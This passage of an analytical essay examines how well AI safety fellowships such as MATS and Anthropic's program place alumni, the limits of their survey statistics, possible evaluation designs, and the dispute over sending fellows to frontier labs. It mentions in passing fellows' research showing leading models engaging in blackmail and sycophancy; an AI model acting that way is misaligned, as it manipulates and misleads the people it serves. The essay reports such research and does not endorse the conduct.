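MATS's 75% includes alumni who join the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic's 35% leaves out fellows who take the same job because it counts only those who join Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety work at other organisations. If as many fellows went elsewhere as joined Anthropic, the program's rate on MATS's definition would be over 70%, close to MATS's own. MATS has not published how many alumni work on safety at any one lab, so outsiders cannot calculate its rate on Anthropic's definition.

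MATS counts alumni by what they are doing now, so its figure excludes someone who joined a lab's safety team in 2023 and left the field in 2025. Anthropic counts everyone who joined after the fellowship, apparently including people who have since left.

Even with a full list of employers, there would be some doubt about who works on safety. MATS lists three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another did both alignment and pretraining there, but the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

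Most programs disclose less than MATS does. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of them, including Astra and the Anthropic fellowship. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measure of success before a round began. LASR Labs, another research program, states only in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such roles or say how many graduates it counted.

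### How much the missing answers matter

Because MATS did publish its response rate, anyone can work out how wrong the 78% from 2024 could be. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in all, and 85 did not respond. Of the respondents, 78%, or 56 people, were doing alignment work. The true share depends on what the other 85 were doing:

- lowest possible share, if none of them did alignment work: 56 / 157 ≈ 36%
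- highest possible share, if all of them did: (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

The same calculation for the 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control gives a range of 22% to 76%. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field are usually less willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share doing alignment work was probably somewhat below 78%. If the 85 who didn't respond were half as likely as the respondents to be doing alignment work, the true share was about 57%.

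Public profiles can narrow the range because they don't depend on anyone answering a survey. MATS probably used them to trace at least some of its alumni, because in autumn 2025 it counted more than 200 pre-2025 alumni at named employers, while only 123 people answered its survey that year. There were at most about 350 pre-2025 alumni, so at least 57% of them were visibly in the field.

MATS gave the total for this group as 80%. If that was a full count, at most 70 people were doing something else. Even if all 70 were among the 157 alumni of the first four rounds, the other 87 (55%) were still working on AI safety. This raises the lower bound from 36% to 55%, although it describes 2025 rather than 2024. MATS has not explained how it counted, and profiles are least reliable for independent researchers, since people may call themselves that while looking for a job.

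More recent alumni seem to have done less well so far. MATS still gave a figure of 80% for pre-2025 alumni when it advertised its autumn 2026 round. If that figure and the 75% were both current, only around 60% of those who finished in 2025 were working in the field, though some of them had only just left the extension.

### What would have happened without the fellowship

Even a perfect count of alumni would not show what the programs caused, because that depends on what would have happened to the same people if they had never taken part. Programs choose applicants who look likely to succeed, and some of those applicants would have succeeded anyway.

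MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, provides some direct evidence of this. Its models used only information from before the program and predicted fairly well which fellows would later publish, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78. These scores are somewhat inflated because the models were tested on the same small groups they were fitted to. In the two rounds where reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the best single predictor. Many of these fellows were already likely to publish something, though MATS may well have helped them publish more or better papers.

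Alumni give MATS a good deal of credit. Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, thinks the program made learning about alignment more than three times as fast as the alternative, independent study of a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism. Jay Bailey, who later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, got significantly further in organisations' hiring processes after MATS than before. Another alumnus would probably not have gone into technical research without the program, but was less than 70% sure the change was for the better.

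Such accounts are useful, but people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise. One respondent to the 2024 survey, who had organised two conferences, gave three answers about the effect of MATS that are hard to reconcile, even if they refer to different conferences: that no version of the conferences would probably have happened without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that it sped them up by more than six months.

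The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be its most significant finding, because people that motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. This is plausible, but their willingness to give up the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, also suggests that they valued the program highly. Even people willing to work unpaid need mentors, who are scarce.

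Ryan Kidd defends MATS by pointing to how poor the alternatives are. In response to an evaluation of another program, he wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who could find no better option. Without MATS, he argued, a junior researcher would typically apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He has also said that many rejected applicants would do best to pursue a doctorate in computer science or work at an ordinary technology company. He argues that people with an offer from a safety organisation would presumably take it, since MATS pays less and is less prestigious.

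Kidd runs MATS, but the argument is reasonable. It is good evidence that most fellows could not have gotten a lab safety job in the month they started, but much weaker evidence about where they would have been two years later, because a doctorate or an engineering job can also lead to a lab. Rejected applicants can also reapply to MATS. MATS reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of repeat applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants.

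Kidd says MATS mainly aims to help people enter the field sooner, not to bring in people who would never have entered it. By this standard, a fellow who joins Anthropic in 2026 instead of 2028 is a success, but a placement rate measured in 2029 would be the same either way. The 2024 survey offers only modest evidence that MATS speeds people up. MATS reports that 10% of alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

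A second counterfactual is whom the lab would have hired instead. If Anthropic would have hired somebody equally good, hiring a fellow doesn't make its safety teams any bigger. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on this. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and concludes that junior researchers are probably the least scarce people in the field. But some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire somebody whose work no trusted colleague has seen. In those cases, a fellowship can fill a job that would have stayed vacant, even if there are plenty of applicants.

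### Comparing applicants near the acceptance line

A much better test would compare the applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Thomas-Walters recommends this design, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, and notes that researchers have used it to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator. In its simplest form:

effect = share of people just above the line who later work on a lab safety team − share of people just below it who do

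The comparison is fair only if the two groups were about equally promising at the start. They probably were, because nobody can rank junior researchers that finely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two people who did best had first been rated "below average".

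She would measure the result 18 months after the admission decision. Two years seems better for MATS because it allows for the long extension and the time labs take to hire.

An evaluator would need every applicant's score or ranking, the admission decision, and each person's job two years later. LinkedIn shows most people's jobs, and MATS already tracks its fellows' publications. The evaluator would also need to record who later joined another program, because a rejected applicant who goes on to Astra has still done a fellowship. Applicants gave MATS their details for admission, not for research, so MATS would need their consent or another legal basis to use them.

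For MATS, comparing applicants near the cutoff is harder than simply looking up the scores that Thomas-Walters suggests programs already have. In summer 2026, people who barely passed the central scoring had almost no chance of a place. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had advanced in the normal way. A comparison at this cutoff would therefore be between two groups of people who nearly all stayed out of MATS.

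The useful cutoff is between applicants who received offers and the roughly 63 on the waiting list. Each stream set this cutoff separately, so an evaluator would have to compare, within each stream, the lowest-ranked applicants with offers and the highest-ranked applicants without them. Anyone admitted from the waiting list would make the comparison less clear.

These groups are small. With n people in each group, and shares p₁ and p₂ who succeed, the smallest difference that the test would detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level is roughly:

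2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The table shows how well fellows would have to do for the test to detect an effect. The middle column uses an invented rate that might suit frontier-lab safety jobs, and the right-hand column uses one that might suit AI safety jobs of any kind.

| People in each group | Fellows' rate needed if 15% of near misses succeed | Fellows' rate needed if 50% of near misses succeed |
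|---|---|---|
| 63, about one MATS round | 36% | 74% |
| 315, about five such rounds | 24% | 61% |

With data from a single round, the test could reliably detect an effect only if MATS more than doubled someone's chance of getting a lab safety job. A full regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it also estimates how success rises with the score on each side of the cutoff. Thomas-Walters therefore wants several programs to pool their data, which is sensible, although the results would reveal less about any one program.

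Even a clear result could mislead if fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection compete for the same jobs. Suppose a lab has 12 openings, and 60 people from each group apply. Without the program, each group might get six jobs. If the lab now gives all 12 to fellows, the test shows a gap of 20 percentage points in hiring rates, even though the total number of hires hasn't changed. This problem is worst for Anthropic's fellowship, because Anthropic both rejects the fellowship applicants and hires for the jobs.

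The test also measures the effect on the weakest people admitted, while labs probably hire mostly from the strongest. The strongest fellows may gain more from a good mentor, but they are also the most likely to have reached a lab without one.

No AI safety program has published a test of this kind, and Christopher Clay's collection of fellows' profiles includes no rejected applicants for comparison. ARENA, the London bootcamp, has looked privately at people near its acceptance line and found that attending had an effect. The effect could come from having ARENA on a résumé rather than from anything people learned there.

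Some critics go further and want MATS to choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objects that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every round matters and admitting slightly worse fellows could do real harm. That is a serious objection to a lottery, at least for anyone who shares his forecast, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who got in.

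### Outside evaluations and the cost of a placement

Of the 17 programs in the audit, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* examined the publication records of 101 people from three online camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, leaving eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

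Arb also surveyed participants, and 17 of 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. If the camp advertised itself as some fellowships do, it could claim a 71% rate, which is nine times the share whose careers it plausibly changed. The ratio may differ for MATS, which is longer, full time and much more selective.

The 7.9% is uncertain because Arb had no comparison group, and some of the eight might have started publishing without the camp. In the survey, four people called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment. If the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. The camp's organisers paid for the study, and two of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, is the study's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Arb disclosed the connection.

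Arb estimated that each new researcher cost roughly $12,000 to $30,000, assuming a conversion rate of 5–10% and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 per 100 participants. The full range under those assumptions was $6,000 to $60,000, and the 1.6% rate with the larger budget would give nearly $190,000. In the discussion afterwards, Arb's researcher estimated that a million dollars would buy 333 years of research, then reduced this to about 75 after discounting later years by 20% a year and leaving out engineers.

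Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the lab fellowships, but the terms of Anthropic's program allow a rough estimate. At the 2026 rates, four months cost about $67,000 in stipend and up to $60,000 in research budget per fellow. If 35% of fellows join a safety team, each hire costs about $360,000, not counting mentors' time. If 20 of every 35 hires would have joined anyway, each additional hire costs about $850,000. The same money also pays for research, so Anthropic may well consider the program worth the money either way.

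According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but has never published the results. Kidd thinks these internal studies may be better than an independent one, because few evaluators understand AI safety well enough to judge which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. He would like to see a capable independent evaluator, and would fund one himself if that were not a conflict of interest. But an evaluator would not need that expertise to find out whether fellows get lab safety jobs more often than people who nearly became fellows. MATS could give an outside evaluator its old applicant rankings, and most of the remaining work would be looking people up.

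## The dispute over sending fellows to frontier labs

Most people who fund or run AI safety fellowships worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about sending fellows to the companies building it, such as Anthropic. Suppose MATS gets a few people a year onto Anthropic's safety teams who would otherwise have written software for a bank. Some funders and organizers think such hires are among the best things a fellowship can produce. Others think the same people would do more good elsewhere, or that the programs partly recruit for companies these critics would like to slow down.

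### The case for joining a lab

Neel Nanda has defended lab jobs, though he admits that working at Google DeepMind makes him "obviously pretty biased". He thinks it is extremely important for the company that first builds human-level AI to have a world-class alignment team. Some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models, and he expects newcomers to learn engineering better at a lab than elsewhere. He defended only jobs on alignment and similar teams, and agreed that it would be bad if fellows hoped to join capabilities teams.

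Access to the newest models matters more for some research areas than others. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that outsiders do excellent interpretability research on open models, because these are now about as capable as the best models of a year or so ago. He thinks oversight and control researchers need the newest models more, because they want to see what happens when a weaker model can no longer supervise a stronger one. Nanda would still point interpretability researchers towards the labs, mainly because the labs have strong teams and few other places hire for this work.

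Safety staff may also influence how a company trains and releases its models. The clearest example from a fellowship is the method for blocking jailbreaks that became part of Anthropic's safeguards. Kidd adds that if a lab had a safer model that performed almost as well as its rivals' models, those rivals would have no excuse for not matching its safety, and regulators and insurers could press them to do so. But safety staff have this influence only while managers listen to them, and OpenAI has dissolved several of its safety teams.

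The third argument is that labs are short of people who care about safety. In the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, one reader argued that the fewer such people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to go. This is plausible if a project's first safety researcher catches more problems than its fiftieth, but not if managers ignore the few who remain. Another critic thought there was almost no chance that OpenAI had even one job in which any qualified person would improve safety faster than capabilities, but that an unusually strategic person might do some good there.

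Marius Hobbhahn thought the real shortage was of jobs. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute as there were places for them, depending on how much training they would need first. He acknowledged that he had no solid method and had just founded Apollo Research. If he was right, labs already had plenty of applicants, and someone starting a new organisation would contribute more than another applicant. He also doubted that new organisations would take people from the labs, which could always offer more money and computing power. Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations, because doing it well is very hard. Hobbhahn had already addressed this kind of worry. He argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of the people involved would otherwise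 have no way to contribute, and some might even join capabilities teams for lack of a better option.

### How many fellows work on capabilities

The lowest figure comes from MATS's 2024 survey, in which one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS first published 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people it had counted had not finished the program before winter 2023–24. Including the two alumni working on capabilities who answered too late would raise the figure to three of 74 (4.1%), which MATS considers misleading because several other alumni also answered late. The correction seems fair, but two of the three worked at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic, which is the outcome critics fear most.

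| Figure | Whom it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey | Working or interning on AI capabilities |
| 4.1% | The same group with two late respondents | The same |
| 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job | MATS alumni, as of 2026 | Not defined |
| About 4.5%, or some 30 people | Christopher Clay's profiles from nine fellowships | Any job at a frontier lab outside its safety teams |

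The 8-to-1 ratio comes from an online comment about "our alumni" at MATS. Kidd probably wrote it, because it also revises an estimate he published in 2023. If the ratio applies to the same people as MATS's 75% placement rate, about 9% of alumni work on capabilities, or around 40 of the 446 people who had taken part by January 2026.

This may not be as much worse than 1.4% as it sounds. In 2024, about 35 respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control, so counting the two late answers, the ratio was already roughly 12 to 1. The share working on capabilities may have grown since then, or MATS may have traced more people.

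Clay's figure is rougher still. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment about what counted as safety, and described his results as directional. The figure includes people in a lab's policy or communications departments, who don't make models more powerful, and leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. Most of the nine programs are also less technical than MATS.

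People also change jobs after a survey. Kidd has mentioned an alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. Others have presumably moved from safety to capabilities. There is no comparable figure for the labs' own programs, which is unfortunate now that Anthropic's fellowship includes reinforcement learning and systems performance.

### Kidd's reply to the critics

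An influential 2022 memo argued that AI safety should not become a mass movement, because rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. Kidd later pointed out in *AI safety undervalues founders* that frontier AI companies had since grown two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. By limiting its own growth, the safety field may have ended up smaller relative to the companies it was trying to keep safe.

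In May 2023, Kidd responded on behalf of MATS to three criticisms: that there were too few jobs for alumni, that the program helped capabilities research by bringing people into machine learning, and that fellows would defer too much to their mentors. On capabilities research, he argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

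This is hard to check. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows what they might have done that season without the program, and allowed more than one answer. Only 21% mentioned an ordinary technology company, while 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor. Evidently few fellows lacked technical skills before MATS, but a question about one winter can't establish where they would have spent their careers.

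Kidd also said that MATS discouraged people who mainly wanted an AI career by advertising mostly through AI safety channels, expecting applicants to know the field's basic arguments, and paying much less than an industry internship. These defenses have weakened as MATS has advertised more widely, and the point about pay does not apply to Anthropic's fellowship.

His main argument was about relative value. He thought one more median MATS fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy progress left to make. He considered it very unlikely that a round would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. Suppose 5 of 60 fellows did go into capabilities. Using the lower value of 5:

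55 − (5 / 5) = 54

The round would still be worth 54 safety researchers. A program would break even if five of every six fellows went into capabilities, so the exact placement rate hardly matters. The result depends almost entirely on the 5 to 10 figure, which Kidd judged rather than measured. The 2026 comment suggests the figure is now closer to 100, but its author also thought 10 was reasonable and explained neither number.

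The comparison with a median capabilities researcher seems to understate the harm. The two early alumni on pretraining were helping to build some of the world's most capable models, not working on image generation. If one such hire speeds up dangerous AI as much as 40 median capabilities researchers, and each safety researcher offsets the harm from 5, then 8 safety hires would only cancel out the harm from one pretraining hire. The pretraining hire's real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic could have hired somebody else. But it could also have filled many of its safety jobs with other people, so anyone who discounts the harm for this reason should discount the benefit too.

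### When safety research makes models better

Another defender of MATS made a related argument with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio is 10 to 1. If MATS then adds 500 people to each side, the ratio improves to 7 to 1, even though half of its fellows went into capabilities. This happens because safety is the smaller field, so the same number of new people increases it by a larger percentage.

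The weakness is that safety research can itself speed up capabilities. Suppose each safety researcher, as a side effect, does as much for capabilities as two capabilities researchers:

- before MATS: (10,000 + 2 × 1,000) / 1,000 = 12 to 1
- after MATS: (10,500 + 2 × 1,500) / 1,500 = 9 to 1

The ratio still falls by three, as it would for any size of side effect. But total effort on capabilities rises by 12.5%, compared with 5% if safety work had no side effect. So the ratio can keep improving while dangerous systems arrive sooner, which means the total also matters to anyone who thinks the main problem is too little time.

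Kidd's own figures can take account of this. If the harm from *k* capabilities researchers cancels the good from one safety researcher, and each safety researcher also does the work of *s* capabilities researchers, the net value of a safety researcher is:

1 − s / k

If *k* is 5, a safety researcher who advances capabilities as much as one capabilities researcher (*s* = 1) still has 80% of the originally estimated value. The value falls to zero if the safety researcher advances capabilities as much as five capabilities researchers (*s* = 5). Most fellows probably contribute far less to capabilities than that, but a few inventions could account for most of the average contribution.

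The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, and it helped turn models that only continued text into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. That brought far more money and people into AI. Asked about this on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people will want a faster plane once they can steer it.

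He was unsure whether RLHF had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought somebody else would soon have invented it, and that a delay of a year or two would have achieved little because there were so few safety researchers to use the time. He also said that some safety research became possible only with larger models. This is a reasonable account of the past, but it is less reassuring now, because many labs hope to have AI systems do alignment research, and a system that can do that could probably also help build its successor.

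A critic of Bergal's case for recruiting more people raised the possibility that a technique might keep today's models well behaved, encouraging companies to build and deploy stronger ones, and then fail on systems much more capable than people. In that case, the safety benefit in Kidd's calculation would be temporary or illusory, but the speed-up would still be real. The critic had once believed an extreme version of this argument but no longer did. Nobody can test the argument yet because such systems don't exist.

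### The career-fair survey

Before a career fair in the winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to meet. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came first among the 23 who answered. A commenter who worked on AI policy found this striking and suspected that most fellows would be more useful at the British or American government institutes for AI safety, at METR, or in new organisations, but accepted that a lab alignment team would be the best place for some.

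MATS replied that the question was only about whom to invite. Most fellows in that round were working on topics where the labs had world-leading teams. Many liked the idea of a government institute or an organisation that tests models, but preferred to continue their current research. More people in the field had also come to believe that most useful alignment research would happen at the labs.

The commenter thought this had cause and effect partly backwards, because MATS had helped create the interests it was citing when it chose the mentors and fellows. The ERA fellowship had given two thirds of its places to governance and related technical work. The commenter wanted MATS to do something similar, since labs can pay for talent far more easily than governments can. Kidd answered that he had tried. MATS had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, one of whom was interested,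 and 25 for the following summer and winter. It had confirmed four governance mentors for summer 2024.

Later figures partly support both sides. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that governance made up about 10% of MATS and had hardly changed in two years. But interpretability had fallen from 44% of fellows' research in winter 2023–24 to around 26%, while evaluations, the specialty of METR and the government institutes, had risen from 18% to about 27%. As a result, fellows' research is now a better match for employers outside the labs.

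In the discussion, MATS also offered some evidence about fellows' motives. It said mentors had given the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows at least 6. A score of 5 meant that a fellow might switch to other work if safety work became too inconvenient for them. One reader objected that many of these mentors worked at labs and were poor judges of whether people wanted lab jobs for the wrong reasons.

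In response, MATS found that 63% of the fellows who scored 5 or lower had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of the others. MATS suggested that lab mentors judged more strictly or had more fellows with weak commitment, and probably both. The reader thought the second explanation much more likely. At most about nine fellows could have scored 5 or lower, so the difference is suggestive but could easily be chance.

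### Building up the field instead

Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks. She thinks many of the people whom safety organisations are only just hiring would do more good by helping to found or lead programs that recruit others. The organisations she lists are Anthropic's safety teams, Redwood, METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, so her objection is to how the whole field divides its people and has little to do with labs in particular.

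Bergal argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. This is true only if persuading people is fairly easy and the friend then does something useful. Bergal concedes that she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with research, and she makes grants for recruiting, so she has an obvious reason to value it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood didn't know how many new hires could do this kind of recruiting, but thought those who could should strongly consider it.

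Recruiting also multiplies any harm the recruits do. One commenter argued that people worried about catastrophic risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if their creation is counted, building up the field has probably been "strongly net negative to date". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it with a long public record of taking the danger seriously. Bergal agreed, and added that so much money now comes into AI from people with no interest in safety that new recruits can do little to speed up its development.

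Habryka nonetheless objects strongly to some of the work in her team's field. He thinks some recruiting is predictably very good for the world and some is predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a program mostly sends people to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A fellowship that leads to a frontier lab would often fail this test, because even a safety researcher there may gain status and valuable shares when the company's models succeed.

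The strongest reply to Habryka is that somebody will hold those jobs, and if everyone who passes his test avoids the labs, the people supervising the most capable models will be those who worry least about the incentives he describes. But his warning is a good reason to look at what fellows do five years later, since a first job in alignment is weak evidence of how someone's opinions will change at a company that is making them rich.

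### Whether fellows can criticize the labs

Anthropic's fellows depend on the company for projects, money and computing power, and many presumably hope for a job there. At least one has probably softened a criticism. MATS fellows get their stipend from a charity, but a lab mentor's opinion can still decide whether the lab hires them.

*A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* argues that commercial incentives also affect which research people choose, by steering idealistic newcomers towards safety work that helps to build better products. In a 2024 discussion of the essay, Habryka suggested that labs like to sponsor interpretability streams at MATS partly because interpretability researchers can easily become ordinary machine-learning engineers and may later move to capabilities work.

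Another participant doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind supported Nanda's stream for this reason, but found the motive plausible for some junior hiring at Anthropic. Habryka accepted that Nanda had unusual freedom. Neither offered internal documents or hiring data, so the labs' motives remain conjecture. The career incentive for fellows is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to plan it. Interpretability leads to more well-paid jobs than philosophy does.

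A participant in the same discussion thought AI companies were generally bad places to think clearly about catastrophic risk. Safety researchers might knowingly choose work that will end up in a product, or they might come to overrate a method's value for safety because their company supports it. The second possibility is more worrying because people can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

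MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' opinions, and in 2023 it housed people from different streams together so that they would argue. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentors'. These measures help with disagreements about research, but they don't make it easier for fellows to criticize a possible employer in public.

Some evidence suggests that fellows can publish unwelcome results. Their papers on blackmail and sycophancy made leading models look bad, and Astra fellows helped write *AI 2027*. Kidd has called the race between labs "very reckless", although his program relies on lab employees as mentors. But a lab may welcome a paper about a flaw in its model and still resent a fellow who says it should not have released the model. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has probably made some people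 more cautious, whatever the reasons for it.

Nobody seems to have compared what alumni say publicly about the labs before and after applying to them. Kidd has said he sympathizes with the worry that young researchers might change their values at a lab or find it hard to warn of dangers, and MATS planned a workshop on lab safety culture for summer 2024. Money may help more than a workshop, because a MATS fellow with a twelve-month extension can publish something a lab dislikes, or turn down its offer, and still pay the rent, while an Anthropic fellow whose four months are nearly over may need the job.
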